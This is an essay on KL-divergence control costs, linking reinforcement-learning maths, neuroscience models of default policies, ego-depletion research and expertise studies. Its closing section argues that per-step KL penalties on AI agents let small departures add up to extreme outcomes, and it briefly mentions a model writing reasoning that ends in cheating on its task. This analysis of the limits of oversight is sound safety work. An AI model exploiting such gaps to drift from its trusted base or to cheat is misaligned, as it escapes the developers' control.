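# Small departures from default behaviour, control costs and extreme outcomes over long horizons

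## Default behaviour, control costs and KL divergence

Several fields describe an agent as having a default behaviour that carries no penalty. The agent can depart from it, but the penalty grows with the size of the departure. Control engineers use this description for machines and neuroscientists use it for the brain. AI developers add such a penalty when they train language models, partly to keep the trained model close to the one they started from. The question is whether keeping each departure small also limits how much an agent can change the world over a long time.

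Suppose someone spends most evenings as they spent the one before, and can resist habit for perhaps half an hour a day. No single day looks remarkable, but over thirty years that half hour a day adds up to about 5,500 hours. If all of them go to one goal, the person's life as a whole may look nothing like the one habit alone would have produced.

An AI agent's developers might start from a model whose behaviour they know and train it to earn reward, minus a penalty at each step for any difference from what the original model would have done. At a given step, an observer would struggle to tell the trained agent from the original model. If the agent runs for a hundred thousand steps, does the penalty still keep the outcome close to anything the original model would have produced?

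These cases belong to separate literatures. The comparison between them is a reconstruction, and the works named below supply only its parts.

### Defaults and the price of leaving them

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. An agent's default policy is the one it follows when it makes no effort to act otherwise. Language model researchers call it the base or reference policy, and control engineers call it the passive dynamics. The control cost is a penalty for departing from the default. Piray and Daw (2021) use the terms "default policy" and "control cost" in *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*, which models how the brain plans. *Online Markov Decision Processes with Kullback–Leibler Control Cost* (Guan, Raginsky and Willett, 2014) gives the clearest reason for including such a cost. The agent can follow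 its default without penalty, but the default may lead to a bad outcome, so the agent has to weigh that harm against the control cost of avoiding it.

Charging for departures requires a way to measure them. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a chosen policy $\pi$ and a default policy $\pi_d$ in a given situation, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_d)=\sum_a \pi(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_d(a)}.$$

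To compute the KL divergence, we divide each action's new probability by its default probability, take the logarithm, and average the results using the new probabilities as weights. The unit is the nat if the logarithm is natural. The divergence is zero when the policies agree and positive otherwise.

The measure is asymmetric because the average uses the new probabilities. An action that the agent has given up adds nothing to the sum, while a rare action that it has taken up adds a lot. Making an event of default probability $p$ certain requires a divergence of at least $\ln(1/p)$ nats, which is 0.69 for a coin toss and 13.8 for a one-in-a-million event. This minimum rises slowly with rarity, and an event a thousand times rarer requires only 6.9 nats more. The minimum is infinite for an event that the default rules out. Guan and colleagues consider this useful because a KL cost then forbids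 every transition that the default forbids.

### One choice worked in full

Suppose an agent chooses between A and B. Its default is to pick each half the time. A is worth 1 unit of reward and B is worth nothing. Each nat of departure costs β units of reward, where β is the penalty coefficient, and here β = 1. If the agent picks A with probability $p$, it gets

$$p-\beta\,\bigl[\,p\ln 2p+(1-p)\ln 2(1-p)\,\bigr].$$

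The best $p$ satisfies $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{1}{\beta}$, which gives $p$ = 0.73 for β = 1. The control cost is then about 0.11 nats, so the agent nets 0.62, against 0.50 for staying with the default. Picking A every time would raise the control cost to 0.69 nats and leave a net 0.31, which is less than the default gives.

Todorov's *Efficient computation of optimal actions* (2009) gives the same example with a coin: heads costs 1, tails costs nothing, and the best bias lowers the probability of heads to 0.27 and raises that of tails to 0.73. Piray and Daw also use the figure of 0.73 to illustrate their model.

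How often the agent picks A depends heavily on β. At β = 10 it picks A with probability 0.525, hardly more than by default. At β = 0.1 it fails to pick A only about once in 20,000 tries. Small departures from the default have a very low KL cost. Moving the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.6 has a cost of 0.02 nats, and moving it to 0.7 has a cost of 0.08, so doubling the departure roughly quadruples the cost. Todorov shows that the same pattern holds for a machine with continuous motion, where the KL cost becomes the usual energy cost in engineering, proportional to the square of the applied force.

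### Many steps

Over a horizon of T steps, the agent maximises expected reward minus β times the summed KL:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi(\cdot|s_t)\,\|\,\pi_d(\cdot|s_t)\bigr)\right],$$

where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $a_t$ the action and $r$ the reward. This objective descends from a class of problems that Todorov, in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, introduced for computational reasons. Planning is ordinarily hard because the best action now depends on the best action at every later step. The Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state through the values of the states that may follow it, therefore contains a maximum over actions. Todorov let the controller set the probabilities of the next state directly and charged it the KL divergence from the passive dynamics. The maximum then has an exact solution,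 and the exponentials of the values obey a linear equation, which a computer solves quickly.

He also interpreted the cost as a payment. Before each transition, the controller sets a price for every possible next state, positive for states it has made more likely and negative for states it has made less likely. It then pays the price of the state that occurs, or collects the amount if the price is negative. The KL divergence is the expected payment. In the example above, the agent pays 0.38 when A occurs and collects 0.62 when B does, for an average net payment of 0.11.

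How does a sum of small charges relate to the departure of the whole course of action? The chain rule for KL divergence answers this exactly. Call the complete sequence of states and actions a trajectory, τ. As Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, sets out, its probability is a product of terms for the agent's choices and terms for the environment's responses. Leaving rewards aside,

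$$P_\pi(\tau)=p(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(a_t|s_t)\,p(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t).$$

Write the same product for the default policy and divide. The environment responds to a given action in the same way whoever takes it, so its terms cancel, and the logarithm turns what remains into a sum:

$$\ln\frac{P_\pi(\tau)}{P_d(\tau)}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln\frac{\pi(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_d(a_t|s_t)}.$$

Now average both sides over the trajectories that the agent actually produces. The left side becomes the KL divergence between the two distributions over whole trajectories. On the right, averaging over the action in each state gives the KL divergence at that step. Hence

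$$\mathrm{KL}(P_\pi\,\|\,P_d)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi(\cdot|s_t)\,\|\,\pi_d(\cdot|s_t)\bigr)\right].$$

The KL divergence over a whole sequence equals the sum of the expected KL divergences at each step. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) states this identity for language models, where each step produces one token, or word fragment.

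*Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) points out that the average must be taken over histories from the first distribution in the divergence, which here is the departing agent's. The sum therefore weights each departure by how often the agent reaches the situation where it occurs. If the agent has reached a situation that the default would almost never reach, the sum already includes the departures that led there, and acting as the default would from then on adds nothing to it.

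A version of the same rule applies within a single step. Many AI agents write text that software then decodes into an action, and many different texts decode into the same action. For these agents, *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) splits the KL divergence of the text into the divergence over actions and the average divergence over wordings given the action. If reward depends only on the action, the best policy departs from the default only in its choice of actions and keeps the default's distribution of wordings for each action. A measured total in nats doesn't show how much comes from each part, so a large total may come mostly from changes in wording, and a small one may come entirely from changes in actions.

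### Reweighting trajectories, and the trouble with luck

With the chain rule in hand, the objective becomes expected total reward minus β times the KL divergence of the whole trajectory. Suppose the agent controls every transition. Then it can choose any distribution over trajectories that the default doesn't rule out, and the long problem has the same form as the choice between A and B, with trajectories as the options. The solution is

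$$P^*(\tau)=\frac{1}{Z}\,P_d(\tau)\,\exp\!\bigl(R(\tau)/\beta\bigr),$$

where $R(\tau)$ is the total reward along the trajectory and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, derive this result, writing costs where the formula here has rewards. Of two trajectories that are equally likely by default, one worth 5β more ends up about 148 times as likely as the other.

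A language model writing a text on its own meets the condition, since the next state is the text so far plus the token it chose. An agent that sends an email and waits for a reply doesn't meet it, and the formula would reweight the reply as well as the agent's own words, making a favourable reply more probable.

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, explains that an agent that follows the formula in a random world acts as if it had some control over its luck, and so takes risks that it shouldn't. For example, suppose an agent with β = 1 and an even default chooses between a safe option worth 0 and a gamble that yields 10 with probability 0.1 and −10 otherwise. The gamble is worth −8 on average, but the formula gives it a value of $\ln(0.1\,e^{10}+0.9\,e^{-10})$, or about 7.7, because the exponential gives the unlikely gain far more weight than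 the likely loss. An agent that used this value would gamble more than 99.9% of the time.

Levine corrects this by holding the environment's probabilities at their true values and letting only the policy vary. The agent then reweights each action by exp(V/β), where V is the action's expected future value, net of later control costs. In the example it gambles about once in 3,000 tries. Todorov had himself acknowledged that his framework could not represent disturbances outside the controller's reach. Bušić and Meyn (2018), in *Action-Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Kullback–Leibler Cost*, add wind and rain to his example of a car climbing a hill, and remark that his solution would have the driver's control action "modify the weather". They split the state into a part that the agent moves and a part that nature moves, and reweight only the agent's part.

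Only the simple formula for the best trajectory distribution fails when the environment is random. The chain rule still holds, because its derivation requires the environment to respond in the same way to both policies, and a random environment can do that.

### A cap, a budget and a price

Discussions of "a KL penalty" or "a KL constraint" often run together restraints that behave very differently over long horizons.

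A per-step cap limits the divergence at each step to ε. By the chain rule, the total divergence over T steps can then reach T × ε. *Trust-Region Behavior Blending for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) writes out this bound for language models. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) has a variant in which one model writes most of a text and a second model takes over at any step where the two diverge by more than ε. The total divergence from the second model is then at most ε times the expected number of steps left to the first.

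A total budget limits the KL divergence summed over the whole trajectory, however long it is. The agent may spread the allowance over many decisions or use most of it on one. Strict budgets like this are less common in the literature, though *Value-complexity tradeoff explains mouse navigational learning* comes close. It models mice looking for a platform and measures the complexity of a path by its summed KL divergence from a naive animal's behaviour, on the grounds that animals can process only so much information.

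A penalty of β per nat of KL divergence does not limit the total divergence in advance. The agent departs from default behaviour wherever the extra reward exceeds the penalty. For example, if an event has a default probability of one in a million and β = 1, the best policy raises that probability to one half when the event is worth about 13.8 units of reward, and to nearly one when it is worth 20. The total divergence therefore depends on which rewards are available. The difficult case is heavy-tailed rewards, where the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential.

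The restraints lead to different results when the choice between A and B is repeated many times. Each cell gives the probability of picking A in each choice, followed by the total divergence.

| Task | Cap of 0.02 nats per step | Budget of 2 nats in total | Price of β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 choices, A worth 1 | 0.60; 2 nats | 0.60; 2 nats | 0.73; 11 nats |
| 200 choices, A worth 1 | 0.60; 4 nats | 0.57; 2 nats | 0.73; 22 nats |
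| 100 choices, A worth 10 | 0.60; 2 nats | 0.60; 2 nats | above 0.999; 69 nats |

Over a longer task, the cap and the penalty allow the agent to depart further from its default in total, while the budget forces it to depart less at each step. Higher stakes change nothing under the cap or the budget, but under the penalty they make the agent abandon its default almost completely.

For any one task, a penalty and a budget can produce the same behaviour. A budget of 11 nats on the task in the top row would have practically the same effect as β = 1. Papers can therefore switch easily between the two, and Bušić and Meyn compute the best policy for a range of weights on reward, so that a designer can see what each amount of control effort achieves. But the two stop matching as soon as the horizon or the rewards change, which happens when an agent works for longer or finds larger rewards than its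 designers expected.

Another restraint limits the probability of each option separately, whereas KL divergence averages over the options. A quantilizer is an agent that ranks its default options by score and samples from the top fraction q in proportion to their default probabilities. No option becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was by default, so with q = 0.01 the probability of a one-in-a-million action can rise to at most one in ten thousand.

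## How people with limited self-control pursue single-minded goals

People can act against habit, but few can do it all day. Yet some give decades to one aim, such as a proof, a business or a political cause. There might be a limit on how much self-control they can exert each hour, a stock of it that they use up, or an effort involved that they weigh against the benefits. These possibilities would allow very different amounts of single-mindedness over a lifetime. Psychologists have argued mostly about the last two, using experiments that last minutes or hours.

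### A default as an aid to planning

Piray and Daw offer a reason why a brain would have a default policy at all. Since the best action now depends on later actions, a new goal would seem to require planning everything again. In the model, the default policy serves as a rough guess about those later actions. The agent stores a table, the "default representation", of how close every state is to every other for someone who follows the default, counting the costs along the way. One matrix multiplication then gives the values:

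$$\exp(v^*/\lambda)=M\,P\,\exp(r/\lambda).$$

Here $v^*$ contains the values of the states, $r$ contains the rewards at the possible goals, $P$ contains the default probabilities of stepping from each state directly to each goal, and $M$ is the stored table. The penalty coefficient λ is the β of the previous section. Changing the rewards at the goals changes only $r$, so the agent can plan again with the old table. The control cost is the difference between this approximate problem and the original one.

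Piray and Daw tested how much the approximation loses by simulating a decision tree with seven levels. Each state led to two others and carried a random cost between 0 and 10, and the agent had to find the path to the bottom with the lowest total cost. Its default was to take either branch with equal probability. Over 100 runs, they compared it with a planner that searched the whole tree and with planners that looked one to six levels ahead and assumed average costs below that. The agent with the default performed almost as well as the full search.

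So an agent with a soft tie to a default at every step can still follow a nearly optimal path, but this depends on the size of the penalty. Committing fully to one of two equally likely branches departs from the default by 0.69 nats, so at λ = 1 the total penalty for a firm choice at all seven levels would be at most 4.9 units, less than the loss a single bad state can cause. The default in this simulation also contained no habits. When Piray and Daw instead trained the default on a goal in one of four rooms and then moved the goal to another room, the agent kept entering the old room and did worse than an agent with an untrained default. When the new goal was in the same room as the old one, the agent with the trained default did better.

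Piray and Daw use the same control cost to explain errors in the Stroop task. Participants see the name of a colour in ink of another colour, such as "red" in green ink, and have to name the ink. They are slower at this than at reading the word, and they make more mistakes. According to Piray and Daw, people read words far more often than they name inks, so their default favours reading. Suppose λ = 1 and the default is to read the word 80% of the time and name the ink 20%. Reading the word on 95% of trials then has a control cost of 0.09 nats, compared with 1.34 nats for naming the ink on 95%. If a correct answer is worth 3 units, the best policy gets the ink wrong on 17% of trials. If it is worth 5 units, errors fall to 3%. In the data Piray and Daw use, from an experiment with 20 people, participants also made fewer Stroop errors when a correct answer could earn them money.

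The model also offers an explanation for why control feels effortful. Departures from the default reduce the agent's score, in the same units as reward, because this penalty makes planning tractable. The agent doesn't use up energy or any other resource, so it can incur the same penalty in the next minute and in the next year.

The model predicts that behaviour falls back to the default when no reward is at stake. Piray and Daw point to experiments in which rats learned that a signal came with a particular food, and separately learned to press a lever for that food. The signal later made them favour that lever even when they were full.

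The Stroop data support the claim that overriding a habit takes effort and that people make this effort more readily when more is at stake. But none of this evidence establishes that the brain's control cost is a KL divergence. Piray and Daw note that the Stroop and lever effects would also appear in models that have the same control cost but no planning, and that other theories derive the same cost from limits on how precisely neurons can encode values.

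### Planning only the next part in detail

A person with a distant goal might never start if they had to plan the whole route first. *The Efficiency of Human Cognition Reflects Planned Information Processing* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of someone packing for a flight, who plans to finish packing and get a car to the airport but leaves planning the walk from security to the gate for later.

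Ho and colleagues model this with partial plans. A partial plan gives action probabilities for every state that the agent might imagine, and these can be sharp in some states and vague in others. The cost of the plan is its KL divergence from a uniform default, summed over the imagined states:

$$C(\tilde\pi,\bar\pi)=\sum_{\tilde s}\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\tilde\pi(\cdot|\tilde s)\,\|\,\bar\pi(\cdot|\tilde s)\bigr).$$

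This sum counts every imagined state equally, however rarely the agent reaches it, unlike the sum over a trajectory in the previous section. It therefore measures how much detail a plan contains, and a detailed plan may still lead to ordinary behaviour. Ho and colleagues computed the best partial plans for a simulated building with four rooms. The plans were detailed at the doorways on the way to the goal and at nearby squares, and vague elsewhere.

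They then tested whether people think for longer when the planning cost is higher. In the first experiment, 50 people each solved 50 small mazes, and the researchers timed the pause before the first move. They compared planning cost with seven other measures of difficulty, including the length of the shortest path and the number of squares that a standard search algorithm examines. Planning cost was the best predictor of the eight, though it explained only about 12% of the variation between mazes in the average pause. The search algorithm's count explained less than 1%.

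In the second experiment, with 60 people, the player's marker vanished for three quarters of a second on half of the rounds and reappeared at a random place in the maze. If people had already planned for that place, they should have moved on quickly. They paused longer the more the best partial plan after the jump diverged from the best one before it. However, this effect shrank when Ho and colleagues added the distance of the jump to the analysis, and distance was the stronger predictor. Some of the delay may be the time it takes to find a marker that has moved a long way.

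The mazes take only seconds, so applying the findings to careers is a guess. If the guess is right, a person can pursue one aim for decades while planning only the next stretch in detail.

### Whether willpower runs out

The view of self-control as a stock comes from the strength model, which Baumeister and colleagues proposed in 1998. In this model, people draw on a single limited resource whenever they override an impulse, so effort on one task leaves less for the next. Psychologists call the shortfall ego depletion. To test for it, they give half the participants a demanding task and the other half an easy one, then compare how the groups do on a second task.

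The early evidence looked strong. In *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications*, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016) recall that their meta-analysis of published studies had found an effect of d = 0.62 (a difference of 0.62 standard deviations between the groups' averages). It covered 83 studies and 198 tests, according to *Understanding Performance Decrements in a Letter-Canceling Task*. But small studies tend to be published only when their results are striking, and when Carter and colleagues corrected for this, the estimate fell close to zero.

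Hagger and others then organised a direct test, *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (2016). Twenty-three laboratories ran the same procedure on a total of 2,141 people. The effect was d = 0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15. *Developing an open science 'mindset'* recounts that the organisers had sought the support of the strength model's proponents beforehand and got the procedure from the researchers who had devised it.

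Dang (2016), in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, objected to the first task. In the original version, participants crossed out every "e" in a text until this became a habit, then followed complicated rules about which ones to leave. The 2016 version gave participants the complicated rules without first building the habit. The objection is serious if self-control means overriding a default, because participants who never formed the habit had less to override.

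Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021), in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, restored the step in which participants form a habit before having to override it. They asked experts on depletion to suggest tasks, and 36 laboratories, with 3,531 participants in total, each ran one of two procedures. In one, everyone spent up to seven minutes crossing out every "e" in a text. Half then switched to complicated rules for up to eight minutes, while the rest continued as before. Everyone then tried to trace three figures, two of them impossible, without lifting the pen, and could give up at any time. In the other procedure, participants spent five minutes writing about a recent trip, and half had to avoid words containing the letters A or N. They then estimated quantities such as the number of seeds in a watermelon, which takes careful thought because people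 don't know the answer.

The demanding first tasks did feel much harder, but the difference on the second tasks was only d = 0.06, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.14. Vohs and colleagues also found that the data were 4.4 times as likely under no effect as under an effect of around 0.30. The writing task produced a much larger difference in reported effort than crossing out letters did (d = 3.09 against 0.46), yet its effect on the later task was almost exactly zero. If effort used up a shared resource, the writing task should have used up more of it. This comparison is imperfect because the second tasks also differed and may not have been equally sensitive.

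There were some hints of an effect. Vohs and colleagues' strict exclusion rules removed 30% of the sample. With everyone included, the effect was statistically significant (d = 0.08). After the demanding letter task, people gave up on the figures about 27 seconds sooner, out of roughly 17 minutes. The effect was also larger among those who said the first task had tired them. Another multi-laboratory study, by Dang and others, found an effect of d = 0.10.

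Researchers still disagree about the evidence for ego depletion. Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, read the results of Vohs and colleagues as inconclusive. *Exercising self-control increases responsivity to hedonic and eudaimonic rewards* notes that some other preregistered experiments found significant effects, though smaller than expected. In *Self-control and limited willpower* (2024), defenders of the strength model call its replicability well established. They emphasize longer and stronger first tasks, and now describe people as conserving willpower before it runs out. *Prolonged exertion of self-control causes increased sleep-like frontal brain activity* gives some support for using longer tasks, since about 45 minutes of self-control changed how people later behaved towards others in two separate samples.

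A few minutes of effort seem to have little or no effect on what people can do next, though an hour may have more. Even if the strength model is entirely right, people must recover from depletion after a night's sleep at the latest, or they couldn't get through a week. A stock of self-control that refills every night limits how far someone can depart from habit in a day, like a per-step cap, but the total departure it allows grows with every day the person lives. Only a stock that never refilled would limit the total over a lifetime, and the strength model doesn't include one.

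### Effort as a price

The main alternatives treat effort as a cost that people weigh against what they stand to gain. Kurzban and colleagues proposed in 2013 that the feeling of effort reflects what a person gives up by staying on a task. *When do we experience effort?* quotes their definition of effort as "the conscious, experienced measurement of the costs" of continuing, above all the opportunity cost. On this view, someone doing accounts feels strain because they could give the same attention to something better, and tiredness in the second task of a depletion experiment would mean that participants had come to see the task as a poor use of their time. *When do we experience effort?* rejects cost-based accounts of what the feeling of effort is, but people could weigh costs in their decisions whether or not the feeling measures them.

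The expected value of control, a theory that Shenhav and colleagues also published in 2013, is closer to Piray and Daw's model. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* describes control as a way to reach outcomes that habitual "default" processes would miss. The brain decides whether to use control, on what, and how much. According to *Cost-benefit trade-offs in decision-making and learning*, people weigh the expected reward against the amount of control the task needs and the effort that control takes.

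Under the two theories, the same act would have a different cost than under a KL penalty. The KL penalty depends on how rarely the person takes the action by default, while opportunity cost depends on how good the alternatives are, regardless of how often the person takes them. For a clerk with nothing better to do, taking up chess problems would carry a high KL penalty but hardly any opportunity cost. The two are hard to distinguish in experiments on the Stroop task, because reading is both the habitual response and the easy one.

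All of these theories predict that people will exert more control when more is at stake, which a fixed stock of willpower would not by itself imply. The evidence on this point is fairly consistent. *Cost-benefit trade-offs in decision-making and learning* reports that incentives change how much people avoid demanding tasks. *Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying the distinct motivational influences of reward and punishment* reports that the kind of incentive matters too, with people responding faster for rewards and more cautiously under penalties. A defender of the strength model could reply that people who conserve willpower would also use it where it matters most. But the model would then also assume that people weigh the benefit of control against the willpower it uses, and that they need a stronger reason to exert control as the day goes on.

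If self-control is mainly a price, someone who cares enough about a goal keeps paying.

### Practice and grit

Research on people who do sustain the effort of pursuing one goal comes mostly from music, sport and chess. Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer (1993), in *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance*, asked violinists at a Berlin academy to estimate how much they had practised alone since childhood. By the age of 18, the best students had practised for about 7,400 hours on average, the good ones for about 5,300, and those training to be music teachers for about 3,400. The researchers also argued that people can sustain such practice for only a limited time each day before they exhaust themselves. The best violinists reached their totals by staying within this daily limit for more than a decade.

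The best students had practised for only 40% more hours than the good students. *Deliberate Practice and Performance in Music, Games, Sports, Education, and Professions* (Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald, 2014) combined the available studies and found that practice accounted for 26% of the variance in performance in games, 21% in music and 18% in sports, but only 4% in education and less than 1% in the professions. These are correlations, and they may arise partly because people who do well have more reason to practise.

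Another line of research studies "grit", a trait that combines perseverance with a lasting interest in the same long-term goals and so comes close to single-mindedness. In *Much Ado About Grit*, Credé, Tynan and Harms (2017) pooled 88 samples with almost 67,000 people. Grit was only modestly related to performance, and it overlapped so much with conscientiousness, a standard personality trait, that the two were hard to tell apart. Constancy of interest, the part of grit closest to pursuing one goal, predicted performance less well than perseverance did, at least for the school grades and similar outcomes that most of these studies measured.

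### Twenty years of slightly unusual hours

No known study measures how far anyone's life departs from their default in nats. An invented case can still give an idea of the sizes involved. Suppose that in any waking hour a person has a 10% chance, by default, of working on a certain goal, and that each hour is independent of the others. With a little effort they raise the chance to 15%. The KL divergence is

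$$0.15\ln\frac{0.15}{0.10}+0.85\ln\frac{0.85}{0.90}\approx 0.012\ \text{nats per hour}.$$

In a 16-hour day, this means 48 more minutes of work. Someone who knew the default exactly and logged every hour would need about 15 days, on average, to conclude with odds of twenty to one that anything had changed.

Twenty years contain 116,800 waking hours. The table gives the totals for this person and for others who depart less or more from the same default.

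| Chance of working in any hour | Nats per hour | Nats over 20 years | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (default) | 0 | 0 | 11,680 |
| 11% | 0.0005 | 63 | 12,848 |
| 15% | 0.012 | 1,430 | 17,520 |
| 20% | 0.044 | 5,190 | 23,360 |
| 50% | 0.51 | 59,700 | 58,400 |

The total of 1,430 nats means that the probability of the default leading to 17,520 hours of work or more is below one in $10^{620}$. Yet the person has done only 50% more work than they would have done by default. Many people wouldn't call that extreme, leaving aside skills and savings that compound.

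A decision can also have larger consequences than its improbability suggests. Suppose someone has a one-in-a-thousand chance, by default, of accepting a job abroad. Deciding to accept it takes 6.9 nats, about as much as five weeks of the extra work above, but may change everything that follows. A total in nats measures how surprising a course of action is, given the default, and not how much it changes.

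If each nat subtracts one unit of reward, someone who values an hour of work on the goal at 0.46 units more than the alternative does best to spend 15% of their waking hours on it, which makes for a slightly unusual life. Someone who values that hour at 2.2 units more, nearly five times as much, does best to spend half their waking hours on it, enough for the goal to consume their life.

### Interest, luck and selection

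The example assumes that everybody has the same default and that the person pushes against it. But people who pursue one goal for decades may have unusual defaults and hardly push at all. A mathematician who thinks about a problem in the shower may be doing what comes naturally, even if it looks like great discipline from outside. For someone whose default is 14%, the control cost of moving to 15% is only 48 nats over the 20 years, a thirtieth of the cost for someone whose default is 10%.

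Some evidence suggests that people differ in how burdensome they find mental effort. Westbrook, Kester and Braver (2013), in *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?*, measured how much money people would forgo to avoid a harder mental task. The amount varied with the task, the reward, people's age and how much they generally engage in thinking. In *The role of objective and subjective effort costs in voluntary task choice*, most participants strongly preferred the easier of two tasks, but some occasionally chose the harder one, especially when it might pay more. Those who did tended to slow down less on it. This fits the idea that some people find the work less effortful, but the tasks were short, and enjoying hard puzzles in a laboratory may have little to do with staying interested in one subject for 20 years. Defaults also shift as people form habits, so early effort may make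 later effort unnecessary.

Luck alone, without any pushing or unusual interest, would be very unlikely to produce the single-minded life in the example if everyone had the same 10% default and independent hours. The luckiest of the world's eight billion people would work only about 650 hours more than average over 20 years, far short of the example's 5,840. Selecting the most extreme of eight billion people can account for an improbability of about 23 nats, but the example requires 1,430.

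This rules out luck from hour to hour, but the calculation assumes that hours are independent. A real person's hours are correlated, because people have jobs, families and lasting interests. Suppose one person in a thousand has a default of 15% and keeps it for life. Then a randomly chosen person has a one-in-a-thousand chance of living this way, an improbability of 6.9 nats, and the world contains eight million such people. A total of 17,520 hours is therefore practically impossible if everyone has the same default, but fairly common if defaults differ in this way.

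Luck matters in another way too, since equal effort can lead to very unequal results. If a million people each put in their 17,520 hours, with a one-in-ten-thousand chance of great success, about a hundred will succeed, and the biographies will be about them. A reader who knows only the biographies will conclude that steady small efforts lead to extraordinary outcomes, even though the same efforts didn't for the other 999,900 people. To find out how often such efforts succeed, researchers would have to choose their subjects before anyone knew who would succeed, and record how they spent their time both when something was at stake and when nothing was.

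## The case that small departures add up to extreme outcomes

Someone who works on a goal for 15% of their waking hours instead of the default 10% does nothing remarkable on any one day, but over twenty years they live a life that the default would almost never produce. An AI agent that acts once a second takes as many steps in a day and a half as that person has waking hours in twenty years. If small departures add up for the person, they should add up much sooner for the agent.

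On this view, a KL penalty can keep an agent close to its default at every step without keeping the outcome close. A question on the forum LessWrong, *how load bearing is kl divergence from a known good base*, points out that training methods limit the change in the probabilities of actions, while developers want to limit the change in the probabilities of outcomes. One reply suggests that the KL term works mostly from sentence to sentence, so it stops a model from producing gibberish but still lets it write long, natural-sounding paragraphs that end in a decision to cheat on its task. The reply offers this as an intuition, without an experiment. The arithmetic examples below make a stronger case, using invented agents with very simple defaults.

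### A steady push in one direction

Suppose an agent's actions move some quantity up or down. Under the default, each step's movement follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The agent shifts the mean to 0.1 and keeps the standard deviation at 1. The KL divergence between two such distributions is half the squared difference between their means, which here is 0.1²/2 = 0.005 nats per step. An observer who guesses from a single step which policy produced it can be right at most 52% of the time.

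The pushes all point the same way, so their total effect grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the default's random movements partly cancel and their standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number. After 100 steps, the pushes have moved the quantity by 10 units on average, which equals the default's standard deviation. After 10,000 steps, they have moved it by 1,000 units on average, ten times the default's standard deviation of 100. Under the default, the probability of moving that far is about $10^{-23}$, yet the total divergence is only 50 nats.

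For a push of size δ over T steps, the distance is δT and the default's spread is √T. If $z$ is the distance in units of that spread, then

$$z=\delta\sqrt{T},\qquad \mathrm{KL}_{\text{total}}=\frac{\delta^2T}{2}=\frac{z^2}{2}.$$

A cap of 0.005 nats per step therefore lets the agent move any number of standard deviations from the default if it runs for long enough. An agent that is penalised β per nat instead of capped would choose the same push of 0.1 if each unit of movement were worth a tenth of β.

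Some proofs about language models add up small divergences in the same way. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), for example, sums the limits for single tokens over a whole turn. If the limit is 0.005 nats per token, a 1,000-token turn can diverge by up to 5 nats, and a hundred such turns by up to 500. To keep the limit for a whole turn fixed, developers would have to tighten the token limit in proportion to the turn's length.

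*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the sum over tokens to limit how much a model's reward on an old task can change after the model trains on a new one. Like the previous proof, it measures the divergence of the old policy from the new one. This reverses the order used here, but the terms add up in the same way. The paper relies on Pinsker's inequality, by which no event's probability can change by more than the square root of half the KL divergence. At 0.005 nats per step, this limit reaches 100% after 400 steps and no longer restricts the change. By then, the probability that the quantity exceeds 20 units has risen from 16% to 84%.

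### Covering the same distance more slowly

The control cost of each step is proportional to the square of the push, so an agent that pushes half as hard for twice as many steps covers the same distance at half the total control cost. The minimum control cost of moving a quantity a distance D in T steps is D²/(2T) nats. The table applies this formula to a distance of 1,000 units.

| Steps | Push per step | Total KL | Default's standard deviation | Chance that the default gets as far |
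|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 5,000 nats | 10 | below $10^{-2000}$ |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 50 nats | 100 | near $10^{-23}$ |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 5 nats | 316 | 1 in 1,300 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.5 nats | 1,000 | 16% |

A patient agent can thus move the quantity any distance using as few nats as it likes. A total budget limits only how many default standard deviations the agent can move it. A budget of 50 nats allows ten, whether one standard deviation is 10 units or a million. The standard deviation may keep growing for as long as the agent runs, and the distance the budget allows grows with it.

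The default alone moves 1,000 units in about a sixth of all million-step runs, and the push only raises the chance to one half, so the last row of the table isn't extreme. If moving that far would be a disaster, the developers should never have relied on the default. But this criticism assumes that they know how the default behaves over a million steps. If they tested it for 10,000 steps at a time, they never saw it come near 1,000 units, and they would reasonably have concluded that it couldn't.

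Over long runs, a per-step cap is a much weaker limit than a fixed total budget. If an agent runs for 100 times as long, it can push the quantity 10 times as far under the budget and 100 times as far under the cap.

### When changes multiply

Money, reputations and computer programs that copy themselves can all grow in proportion to their size, so their random steps belong on a logarithmic scale. Suppose each step changes the logarithm of an agent's wealth by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.01, so that wealth typically rises or falls by about 1%. A push of a tenth of a standard deviation adds 0.1% per step. Over 10,000 steps, the push adds 10 to the logarithm, which multiplies wealth by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Under the default, wealth ends up between 0.37 and 2.7 times its starting value in about two thirds of runs.

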